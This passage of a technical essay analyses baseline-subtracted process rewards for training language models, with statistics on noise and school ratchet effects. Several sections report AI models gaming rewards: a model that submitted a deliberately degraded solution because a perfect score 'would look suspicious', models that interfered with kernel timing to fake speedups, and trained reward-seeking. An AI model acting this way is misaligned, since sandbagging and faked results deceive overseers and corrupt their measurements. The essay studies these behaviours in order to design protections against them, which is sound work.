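Averaging four independent marks for each trace would raise the reliability of the process score from 0.80 to 0.94. With the original correlation at 0.48, the reliability of the surplus would rise from 0.68 to 0.84, and the bonus for noise in the marks would halve. But each batch would need 4,096 judge calls instead of 1,024. A judge that always chooses its most probable output would also repeat its first answer, so the developer would have to vary the wording of the instructions or use several judge models, which may still share many errors.

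Averaging more marks cannot reveal a difference if the true qualities are identical, as in the last row of the earlier table. In that case, averaging four marks would raise the reliability only from 0.09 to 0.15, and all of that signal would be remaining overlap.

Schools can reduce noise by averaging scores over several years. Kane and Staiger found that forecasts of a school's future performance could explain more than twice as much of the variance when they used the best weighted average of past scores rather than a single year of data. Simple averages usually achieved more than half of that improvement. A language model's responses are new each time, so a developer has to score each response repeatedly instead of waiting for next year's results.

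**Shrinkage.** A statistician can pull each noisy estimate towards the mean in proportion to its unreliability. If true surpluses average zero, this means multiplying each measured surplus by

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true surpluses and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance for response $i$. When all responses are equally noisy, they all shrink by the same factor, which has the same effect as lowering the weight of 0.05. Shrinkage becomes useful when the noise differs. If the true surpluses have a standard deviation of 0.10, the factor is 0.80 for the clear trace in the example and 0.31 for the vague one. Shrinking before taking the positive part changes their average bonuses to 0.016 and 0.012, which puts the better reasoning ahead.

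To do this, the developer must estimate the noise for every response, which requires several marks for each one. The estimate must also include errors that repeated marks share. In the study of height, Bitler and colleagues found that ordinary shrinkage, which allowed only for differences between pupils, treated chance differences between whole classes as effects of teachers. The estimated effect of teachers on height fell to zero only when they used several years of data to separate lasting effects from these chance differences. Marks from one judge can similarly agree because the judge misread the trace the same way each time.

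Economists have also used shrinkage to correct attenuation, by replacing a noisy predictor in a regression with its shrunken version. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2026), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, show that this requires the strong assumption that the amount of noise does not help predict the result once the predictor's true value is known. For a baseline, the assumption would fail if the reward model scored long answers less consistently and those answers tended to follow better reasoning than other answers of the same quality.

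**Errors-in-variables correction.** Chen and colleagues recommend an older method that avoids this assumption. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the predictor:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\text{Cov}(P, O)}{\text{Var}(O) - \overline{\sigma_O^2}}$$

In the example this gives 0.48/(1 − 0.20) = 0.60, the correct slope. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in 10,058 American neighborhoods. In one setting where the amount of noise had only a small effect on the result, the mean squared error was about 78 times as large with shrinkage as with the older correction. They also proved that, without stronger assumptions, no well-behaved method can do better than the older correction in large samples.

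The correction needs a good estimate of the noise in the outcome score. If the developer thought the reliability was 0.60 when it was really 0.80, the corrected slope would be 0.80, and the program would subtract too much. Scoring an answer repeatedly with the same reward model would not improve the estimate, because the score would be the same each time. Using several reward models might improve it, if their errors are independent.

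Even an accurate correction makes the surplus slightly noisier, because a steeper slope subtracts more of the outcome score's noise along with its signal. In the example, this lowers the reliability from 0.68 to 0.65. The surplus no longer contains any of the answer's true quality, but it correlates negatively with the measured outcome score, so an answer that scores high by luck gets a smaller bonus for its reasoning.

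The correction also applies only to the slope, not to the bonus for noise. No similarly simple correction exists for the positive part, whose graph has a sharp corner at zero. Chen and colleagues prove that regressions involving such functions of a noisy quantity can need exponentially more data for each improvement in accuracy, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions about the distribution of true values. A developer would face this problem when estimating how much a truly positive surplus improves people's ratings of the answers.

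The simplest way to stop rewarding noise is to keep negative values instead of setting them to zero. In the earlier example, the clear trace would then average 0 and the vague one −0.05, however noisy the marks were. This needs no extra judge calls or noise estimates. The developer would also have to keep low marks in the first conversion, or noise around the "adequate" mark would still earn a reward. Besides turning the method into a weighted sum, the main drawback is that an unluckily low mark reduces the total reward.

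A developer who wants to keep a pure bonus could instead reward only the part of the surplus above one standard deviation of noise. This would reduce the average reward for noise alone from 0.40 to 0.08 standard deviations. But it would also give little reward for real improvements smaller than the noise, and the threshold would have to be higher for traces with noisier marks.

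## Can the baseline be moved?

Noise moves a baseline, and someone whose reward depends on the baseline may also have a reason to move it deliberately. This is a known problem with people, who can often work out how this year's results will affect next year's target.

### The ratchet effect in North Carolina

Holding back this year to keep next year's target low is called the ratchet effect. *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) measured it in North Carolina's schools.

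Macartney's 2014 working paper explains the basic idea with a model that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1980. A worker produces $y_t$ in year $t$ and earns $b$ for every unit above a target of $k$ times last year's output. One extra unit earns $b$ now but raises next year's target by $k$ units. If the worker values a dollar next year at $\delta$ dollars today, the extra unit is really worth

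$$b(1 - \delta k)$$

With a bonus of \$100 per unit, a $k$ of 0.7 and a $\delta$ of 0.95, the worker gains only \$33.50 from producing one more unit.

Schools are slightly different, because pupils keep some of what they learn. An extra point this year raises next year's target by $k$ points, but it also raises next year's score by $\gamma$ points, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. A school therefore has a reason to hold back only if $k$ is larger than $\gamma$, which Macartney believes was the case in North Carolina.

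From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if the pupils beat a growth target based on their earlier scores. High fifth-grade scores therefore raised the same pupils' target for sixth grade. A K-8 school (kindergarten to eighth grade) faced that higher target itself, but pupils at a K-5 school left after fifth grade, so another school faced it.

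In a simplified version of Macartney's model, a school's effort in a given grade, relative to its effort without a ratchet, is

$$e = 1 - \delta(k - \gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\delta\gamma)^i$$

where $n$ is the number of later tested grades in the same school. The table uses invented values of 1 for $\delta$, 0.9 for $k$ and 0.8 for $\gamma$.

| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
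| Effort in a K-5 school | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Effort in a K-8 school | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The model predicts that K-5 schools will try harder in every grade they share with K-8 schools, and that the gap will be largest in fifth grade.

K-5 and K-8 schools differ in other ways, so comparing their fifth-grade scores alone would not test this. Before the reform, 94 percent of K-8 schools but only 46 percent of K-5 schools were in small towns or rural areas. Macartney therefore used three comparisons at once, a design called triple differences. Comparing scores before and after the reform removes lasting differences between schools. Comparing that change between K-5 and K-8 schools removes trends they share. Comparing fifth grade with fourth removes anything that changed in only one kind of school but affected both grades equally, such as families moving into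 rural areas.

The 2015 version of the study gives these increases in average scores after the reform, adjusted for the characteristics of pupils, schools and teachers.

| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-5 schools | 6.79 | 7.52 | 8.77 |
| K-8 schools | 6.74 | 7.05 | 7.31 |
| Difference, calculated before rounding | 0.04 | 0.47 | 1.46 |

The pattern matches the prediction. The triple difference is 1.46 − 0.47, or 0.99 points, which is 5.9 percent of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. With fewer adjustments, it was as low as 4.7 percent. For comparison, Macartney cites research that puts the effect of differences between teachers at 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation. Scores rose in K-8 schools too, so the ratchet seems to have reduced the improvement without reversing it.

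The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.44 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9. But several checks supported the result. Among schools that never changed their range of grades, the triple difference was larger, at 1.66 points. The effect was smaller when Macartney pretended that the reform had begun in a different year.

The comparison with K-6 schools is less convincing. They keep fifth-graders for only one more year, so their gap with K-5 schools should be smaller than the K-8 gap. In the full sample, their fifth-grade gap was larger, 2.84 points against 1.46. Macartney attributes this to the many K-6 schools that became K-5 schools during the study. Among schools that kept the same grades, only 36 were K-6, and the K-6 triple difference was positive but not statistically significant.

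A principal can also respond to the ratchet by moving good teachers between grades, without anyone working less hard. To separate this from effort, Macartney split the effect between teachers who had changed grades since the reform and those who had not. In this smaller sample, the total effect was 1.41 points, of which 0.71 came from teachers who had stayed and 0.70 from those who had moved. Effort should explain all of the 0.71 and part of the 0.70, so Macartney concludes that effort was probably the main cause. The split is imprecise because each part has a standard error of about 0.4. A principal might also have chosen to keep a strong teacher in fifth grade, and that decision would be counted as effort in this split.

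Macartney's remedy is to lower $k$ until it equals $\gamma$. A good year then raises next year's target and next year's score by the same amount, so a school gains nothing by holding back. But this also makes the target easier, which may weaken the reason to work hard this year.

### Giving a worse answer to earn a larger surplus

In the checklist reward, a response can lower its own baseline and so raise the surplus by giving a worse answer. But a worse answer also lowers the outcome reward, which has a much larger weight.

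Let $w$ be the weight on the surplus, $o$ the outcome reward and $c$ the process reward. As long as the surplus is positive, the part of the total reward that depends on the two scores is

$$0.9\,o + w(c - \alpha o) = (0.9 - w\alpha)\,o + wc$$

Giving a worse answer after the same reasoning raises the total reward only if $w\alpha$ is greater than 0.9. Liu and colleagues set $w$ to 0.05, and the cap on individual ratios limits $\alpha$ to at most 5. So $w\alpha$ is at most 0.25, and a worse answer never raises the total reward. The table shows how the total reward changes when the outcome reward falls by 0.10.

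| Surplus weight | $\alpha$ | Product | Change in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | −0.0875 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.0650 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.0100 |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.5, a developer would have to raise the weight from 0.05 to more than 1.8 before worse answers could earn more reward. At an $\alpha$ of 5, the threshold is only 0.18, but few responses could earn more this way even then. The process reward cannot exceed 1, so only answers with an outcome reward below 0.2 could have a positive surplus.

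Capping the total reward at 1 leaves a small gap in this protection. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a response with perfect scores for both answer and reasoning would earn 1.025, which the program reduces to 1. Its answer could be 2.7 raw points worse and the response would still earn 1, so training would neither favor nor discourage the worse answer.

A response also changes $\alpha$, but as long as its ratio is below the cap, this only multiplies its surplus by 0.99 (see the section on choosing a baseline). A negative surplus stays negative, so a response cannot earn a bonus this way. The break-even weight at an $\alpha$ of 0.5 rises from 1.80 to 1.82.

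### Holding back for the benefit of later responses

A response also affects the baselines of the responses that the program scores after it. This is closer to what happened in North Carolina.

Suppose a response has an outcome reward of 0.8 and enough of a surplus to earn a bonus, and the model could lower its process reward from 0.5 to 0.4. Its ratio would fall from 0.625 to 0.5, and $\alpha$ would end up 0.00125 lower than otherwise. The effect on each later response is tiny and fades by 1 percent each time, but it adds up. If all later answers also have an outcome reward of 0.8, their baselines fall by a total of

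$$0.8 \times 0.125 \times 0.01 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = 0.099$$

The response itself loses 0.99 × 0.1, which is also 0.099, so the later gains cancel the loss if every later response earns a surplus. This is Weitzman's model with $k$ and $\delta$ both equal to 1, where one more unit of output is worth nothing. A worker who valued current and later bonuses equally would have no reason to improve the reasoning, because better reasoning would raise later baselines by as much as it earned.

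Such a worker could even gain reward overall by choosing carefully when to hold back. A trace that falls short of its baseline earns no bonus anyway, so making it worse loses no bonus and still lowers $\alpha$. Holding back on poor answers also helps, because a change in the process reward has a larger effect on their ratio. If the outcome reward in the example were 0.4 and later answers still averaged 0.8, the response would lose 0.099 and later responses would gain a total of 0.198, both before multiplying by 0.05.

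The training program does not reward this strategy. It treats $\alpha$ as a fixed number when it calculates an update, so a response that holds back gets no credit for lowering later baselines. Such responses become rarer because they score below their group's average. If some of the responses that benefit from the lower baselines are in the same group, they raise its average and make the advantage of the response that held back slightly lower.

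Most of the later benefit has no effect on training either. When every response in a later group has a positive surplus, lowering $\alpha$ raises all their rewards by similar amounts, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shared part of the increase.

Liu and colleagues saw $\alpha$ fall during training, which they attribute to answers improving faster than reasoning. Holding back could also cause the fall, but their explanation is much more likely given how the updates work. Plotting the average process reward would help distinguish the two. If it rose or stayed level as $\alpha$ fell, the model was not holding back.

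### Models that reason about their own training

Holding back could become more likely if a model understood how its training worked and wanted high rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related tendency, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

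A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

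They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied.

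Rewarding a model for exploiting a flawed score may strengthen its tendency to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. A model that learned to game its checklist marks might therefore become more sensitive to the grader in other ways.

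None of these experiments tested whether a model would hold back to lower a later baseline. To do so, it would have to know that the baseline depended on earlier responses, and care about the rewards for responses other than the one it was writing. But models have deliberately done worse because of how a grader might react. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos, in which a model with unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a degraded solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

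Group-relative training might not remove a consistent habit of holding back. If the model holds back equally in all eight responses in a group, the average falls too, so the habit doesn't lower any response's score relative to the others. The habit could then survive, although training would not strengthen it.

The simplest protection is to estimate $\alpha$ before training and keep it fixed, so that the model could gain nothing by influencing it. But a fixed ratio would become outdated as the model improved. A developer could instead update the ratio using responses from a separate frozen model, but these updates would not reflect changes in the model being trained.

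### Rewarding improvement on a first attempt

A model can move the baseline more directly when a developer rewards it for improving on its own first attempt. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used such a reward in a method called SCoRe. The model answered a problem, was told that the solution might contain an error, and answered again.

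The Google DeepMind researchers wanted a model's second attempts to be better than its first. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics test on its first attempt but only 41.4 percent on its second. When they rewarded the model simply for a correct second answer, it learned to give much the same answer twice, so they added a bonus for improvement.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $a$ be the size of the bonus. The sum of the rewards for the two attempts is

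$$r_1 + r_2 + a(r_2 - r_1) = (1 - a)\,r_1 + (1 + a)\,r_2$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, the first term is negative, so a right first answer lowers the sum unless it makes the second answer more likely to be right. Kumar and colleagues set $a$ to 10.

| First and second answers | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
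| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training both attempts on the sum of their rewards would strongly encourage the model to fail first and then succeed. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the second.

A developer might give the first attempt some credit for the second, since a good start can help. If the first attempt receives a share $d$ of the second attempt's reward, the coefficient on $r_1$ becomes $1 - da$. Failing first then earns more reward whenever $da$ is greater than 1 and the second answer would have been right anyway. With a bonus of 10, sharing more than a tenth of the later reward is enough. Kumar and colleagues tried a share of 0.8 with a bonus of only 1, which is below the threshold. The model still tended to repeat its first answer, so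 the experiment does not show what a larger bonus would have done.

The model cannot change its first attempt while writing its second, so the subtracted $10r_1$ is the same for every possible second attempt and on average has no effect on what the model learns. That leaves $11r_2$, so the bonus works mainly by making a right second answer worth 11 times as much, rather than by measuring improvement. Removing the bonus lowered second-attempt accuracy in mathematics from 64.4 to 62.6 percent, a difference of nine problems out of 500. Kumar and colleagues could test whether the subtraction matters by rewarding right second answers with 11 and subtracting nothing.

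SCoRe also has a preliminary stage that trains second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. In this stage, the penalty for changing the probabilities of first attempts is 10 to 25 times as heavy as in ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues added the stage to stop the two attempts from becoming too alike, but it also prevents the model from learning to fail on the first attempt. In the main stage the penalty returns to its usual weak level, so most of the protection against this comes from the separate rewards.

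The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | Second attempt, before | Second attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, mathematics | 52.6 | 60.0 | 41.4 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 53.7 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |

The model clearly did not learn to fail its first attempts in mathematics. The drop in programming is only two problems out of 164. Training on a single attempt raised first-attempt accuracy in mathematics to 61.8 percent, so learning to correct answers may have made first attempts slightly less accurate by comparison, but the difference is only nine problems.

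Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found what can happen without separate rewards. They trained both attempts on a single reward, which can be written as

$$r_2 - s\,r_1$$

where each $r$ is the share of tests that the program passes. When $s$ was 1, so that the reward was simply the improvement, training often increased it by making the first attempt worse. When $s$ was 0, the model did not learn to correct itself. They chose 0.5.

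It may seem odd that 0.5 works, because a good first attempt still lowers the reward directly. But the second attempt often reuses the first. Suppose a right first attempt leads to a right second attempt with probability $p$, and a wrong first attempt does so with probability $q$. Treating each attempt as simply right or wrong, a right first attempt pays if

$$p - q > s$$

This is impossible when $s$ is 1, since the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. After Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, $p$ was about 0.96 and $q$ about 0.20 on their main programming benchmark. The difference of 0.76 is well above 0.5, but it probably overstates how much a right first attempt helps, because first attempts are more often right on easy problems, where the second attempt would usually succeed anyway.

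After training, the model scored 45.0 percent on first attempts at that benchmark and 54.2 percent on second attempts. The original model, given three worked examples, had scored 43.8 percent on first attempts, so there is no sign that first attempts got worse.

Cho and colleagues also found that SCoRe's preliminary stage failed on small models. The penalty for changing first attempts grew out of control, and the reward fell to zero. They suggest that the small models' second attempts were almost copies of the first, so penalizing changes to the first attempts also kept the second ones from improving. The collapse did not occur when they trained a model beforehand to write two different answers.

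Both teams kept the saved version of the model that earned the highest reward during training. This would be risky if the model can move the baseline. In the checklist reward, a version with a lower $\alpha$ could earn a higher reward without reasoning any better. Scoring all the saved versions with the same $\alpha$ would prevent this.

### Inflated speedups

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Some developers train or test models on making programs run faster, and score each program by its speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program. The reference is the baseline, although the score is a ratio instead of a difference. A speedup can look too large because the reference is needlessly slow or the model's program is timed incorrectly.

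Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found both problems in KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that require fast programs for graphics processors. The usual reference programs did not use a faster mode of arithmetic that modern processors support, so a model could get a large speedup just by switching it on, which takes one line of code. The researchers switched it on for the reference and added hidden tests to catch programs that worked only on the standard inputs. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than the reference on average.

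The stronger reference alone affected 21.2 percent of the tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6 percent, and both affected another 2.4 percent. On tasks that combine several operations, the stronger reference lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85.

The result still depends on the choice of reference. Zhang and colleagues did not use PyTorch's automatic compiler, which would have made the reference faster on many of the harder tasks. But when they repeated the test with a lower-precision number format, for which the reference already used the faster hardware, GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 1.63 on the combined operations. Each model also wrote its programs in a single round, without feedback from running them, so the results may understate what models can do with more attempts.

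A slow reference distorts reported results more than it distorts training. Suppose the faster setting cuts the reference's running time from 20 to 10 milliseconds, and a model writes three programs for the task.

| | 8 ms program | 10 ms program | 16 ms program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup over the 10 ms reference | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Speedup over the 20 ms reference | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Advantage, either reference | +1.14 | +0.16 | −1.30 |
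| Advantage, only speedup above 1 counts, 10 ms reference | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Advantage, only speedup above 1 counts, 20 ms reference | +1.14 | +0.16 | −1.30 |

The slow reference doubles every speedup, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the doubling, so the slow reference affects training only when the reward has a cut-off. If the developer rewards only the part of a speedup above 1, training with the slow reference encourages the 10-millisecond program, which is only as fast as what users could already get.

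False timing is more dangerous in training because it affects only the program that causes it. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the KernelBench tasks with speedup as the reward. The model began to write programs that interfered with the timing and appeared to be 18 times faster, although the computation was no faster. If one of eight otherwise equal programs did this under group-relative training, it would get the same large advantage whether its false speedup was 1.8 times or 18 times.

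Li and colleagues warn that people often have to inspect the programs carefully to notice such tricks, and they developed stricter rewards and training procedures in response. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 programs that still beat the reference after their corrections. Both models flagged six, and a manual check confirmed that four of these exploited the test.

Another solution is to replace the reference program with a physical limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shortest possible running time for each task from the amount of calculation and data involved and the processor's capacity. A program scores 0.5 if it matches a chosen reference and 1 if it reaches the limit. Better software does not change the limit, but the score still depends partly on the reference.

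A physical limit does not prevent false timing either. When the NVIDIA researchers ran an AI agent on the benchmark, their checks flagged 14.5 percent of its submissions for reward hacking. The researchers run each program in a separate process, fix the processor's clock speed, clear stored data between runs, and scan the code for known tricks.

### Who can move which baseline

Before using a baseline, a developer can ask who or what can change it and whether doing so would raise the reward. The last row is about the score itself, which can inflate a surplus just as a low baseline can.

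| Baseline or score | Who or what can move it | When moving it pays | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' earlier scores | The school that taught them last year | When the school keeps the pupils and their target rises faster than their scores | Give earlier scores less weight in the target |
| Outcome reward in the checklist baseline | The answer in the same response | When the surplus weight times $\alpha$ is above 0.9 | Keep the product well below 0.9 |
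| Running ratio $\alpha$ | Every earlier response | Only if the model cares about the rewards of later responses | Fix $\alpha$ before training |
| Mean reward of other responses to the prompt | Those other responses | Never for a single response, which cannot affect the others | None needed |
| Older copy of the model in RLP | Earlier training updates | Never, because the copy's score cancels | None needed for training |
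| Model's own first attempt | The model, before its second attempt | When the first attempt shares in a large enough bonus for improvement | Credit each attempt only with its own reward |
| Running time of a reference program | The developer who chooses its settings | In reported results, and in training if the reward has a cut-off | Use the fastest ordinary settings or a physical limit |
| Measured running time of the model's program | The program itself | Whenever the false time goes unnoticed | Isolate the timing and inspect unusually fast programs |

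## Testing whether the subtraction helped

Liu and colleagues tested the Thinking Checklist Reward on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 13,827 training prompts and the same settings for each. The two most relevant comparisons are with plain training, which uses only the outcome and format rewards, and with an unsubtracted version, which adds the process reward without subtracting a baseline, presumably with the same weight of 0.05.

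GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of final answers, presented in random order, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The questions came from Vicuna Eval (80), Dolly Eval (200) and the BPO test set (200). The gain on each set is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. For example, Qwen2.5-7B with the checklist reward won 51.25 percent of its Vicuna comparisons with plain training and lost 35 percent, a gain of 16.25 points. The table gives the average gain over the three sets, with 95 percent intervals for all 480 comparisons pooled.

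| Model | Gain over plain training | Published interval | Gain over unsubtracted version | Estimated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +8.58 | 0.2 to 16.0 | +8.00 | −0.3 to 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.92 | 1.9 to 17.5 | +2.83 | −5.2 to 11.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | +9.25 | 0.6 to 16.7 | +8.83 | −0.2 to 16.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +7.67 | −0.6 to 15.0 | +1.67 | −6.2 to 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | +7.75 | −1.5 to 14.6 | +5.33 | −3.4 to 13.0 |

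The published intervals extend about 8 points either side, and two include zero. Liu and colleagues give no intervals for the second comparison, which is the one that tests the subtraction. The last column gives estimates of these intervals based on the published win and loss rates, assuming the comparisons are independent. The same calculation reproduces the published intervals to within half a point.

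All five intervals include zero, two of them only just. But all five gains are positive, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good. Treating the five models as repetitions of one experiment gives an average gain of 5.3 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 9.2. This is moderate evidence that the version with subtraction produces better answers, though it is a little weaker than it looks because the five models shared training prompts and test questions.

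The checklist reward's gain over plain training is surprisingly large. Plain training beat the untrained models by an average of 8.75 points, and the checklist reward then beat plain training by 8.83. A bonus with a weight of 0.05 seems to have helped as much as all the rest of the training. This is possible if the outcome rewards often nearly tie, which magnifies the bonus's effect. Luck may also have enlarged the gain.

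### AlpacaEval and the other checks

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. Judges often prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), this rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. The table gives it in percent.

| Model | Plain training | Unsubtracted version | Checklist reward |
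|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.74 | 11.47 | 13.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.05 | 24.49 | 25.79 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.13 | 12.67 | 13.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.85 | 16.20 | 16.87 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 4.28 | 4.85 | 5.96 |
| Average | 13.81 | 13.94 | 15.03 |

The checklist reward scores highest for every model, though for Llama3.1-8B its lead over plain training is only 0.02 points. With 805 prompts, an ordinary win rate of 14 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most of the individual differences could be noise. The checklist reward also leads on the benchmark's two other win rates, but these are calculated from the same answers, so they add little independent evidence.

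*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled rate and rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. That correlation covers 38 models of very different ability, so it does not show that people would notice a one-point difference.

Liu and colleagues repeated the Vicuna comparison against plain training using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, as the judge. Its judgments also favored the checklist reward for all five models. This makes it less likely that a quirk of GPT-4.1 explains the preference, but with only 80 questions, the interval for any one model extends about 20 points either side. They did not have Gemini judge the unsubtracted version.

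On Qwen2.5-7B, the checklist reward also beat both a single overall mark for the trace and a seven-item checklist shared by all prompts. These results support writing a checklist for each prompt, but neither comparison tests the subtraction.

The longer reasoning traces that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with the checklist reward may themselves have improved its answers. Length also varies between training runs. In *QLPO* (2026), three runs of ordinary group-relative training on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2,095 tokens, with a standard deviation of 245. A developer could train a version with a small bonus for length alone and measure how much of the gain it reproduces.

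### Explanations the experiment leaves open

When all surpluses are positive and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the subtraction only makes the process reward count for about 3 percent more. That change is far too small to explain an average gain of 5 points.

Keeping only the positive part is a better explanation, because it removes differences among weaker traces, where the judge's scores may be mostly noise. The AlpacaEval averages fit this, since adding the whole process reward barely improved them.

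As the ratio $\alpha$ falls during training, the baseline shrinks and fewer traces fall below it, so the two versions become more alike. If the positive part is responsible for the advantage, most of the advantage should arise early in training. Comparing models saved at several points in training would test this.

Chance differences between training runs could also explain the result. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) points out that tests of this kind compare particular trained models. A second run of the same method might produce a better or worse model.

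The size of this variation depends on the task. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) ran each of 84 training settings twice and estimated a standard deviation of 0.8 points per run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model on Greek reasoning three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than the spread in these scores.

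*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward with a similar structure. The reward was for agreement between a model's answers beyond the level expected by chance, and it could be negative. Its effect on the main measure was no larger than the 1.3 to 2.8 point change from using a different seed.

### How large a test would have to be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For pairwise comparisons it becomes

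$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gain and $V$ is the variance of one result, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

In the experiments above, $V$ was between about 0.77 and 0.88. With $V$ at 0.8 and a true gain of 3 points, the formula gives

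$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.8}{0.03^2} \approx 7{,}000$$

This assumes that the questions are independent and that each model answers each one once. With 480 questions, the smallest gain that a test would detect 80 percent of the time is 11.4 points, larger than any gain in the first table.

Sampling several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose real differences between questions contribute 0.1 to the variance, and randomness in the answers and judgments contributes 0.7. Comparing eight independent pairs of answers per question would reduce $V$ to 0.1 + 0.7/8, or about 0.19, and the number of questions needed to about 1,600. But 480 questions would still be too few, however many answers were sampled for each, because extra answers cannot reduce the 0.1.

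*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding questions does not reduce the variation due to the choice of judge, instructions and sampling temperature. A thorough test would therefore use several judges and several versions of their instructions.

A similar formula gives the number of training runs. If runs of the same version have a standard deviation of $s$ points, each version needs about

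$$m = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, assuming enough test questions to make evaluation noise negligible. For a 3-point gain, this is 2 runs if $s$ is 0.8, 7 if $s$ is 2, and 34 if $s$ is 4.4, the figure that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found. Very small numbers of runs need a slightly larger allowance, since $s$ is then uncertain too.

Occasional extreme runs make averages especially unreliable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two training conditions with five seeds each. Three runs in one condition made very large gains and none in the other did. The averages differed by 35.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.25$).

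Liu and colleagues trained on two GPUs, so repeating the experiment on one or two models should be feasible. A sensible first step is to train the plain version twice with different seeds and compare the results as if they came from different methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test on two samples from the same model. If two plain runs differ by 5 points, a 5-point gain with the checklist reward could be due to the seed alone.

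### Controls that separate the subtraction from the clip

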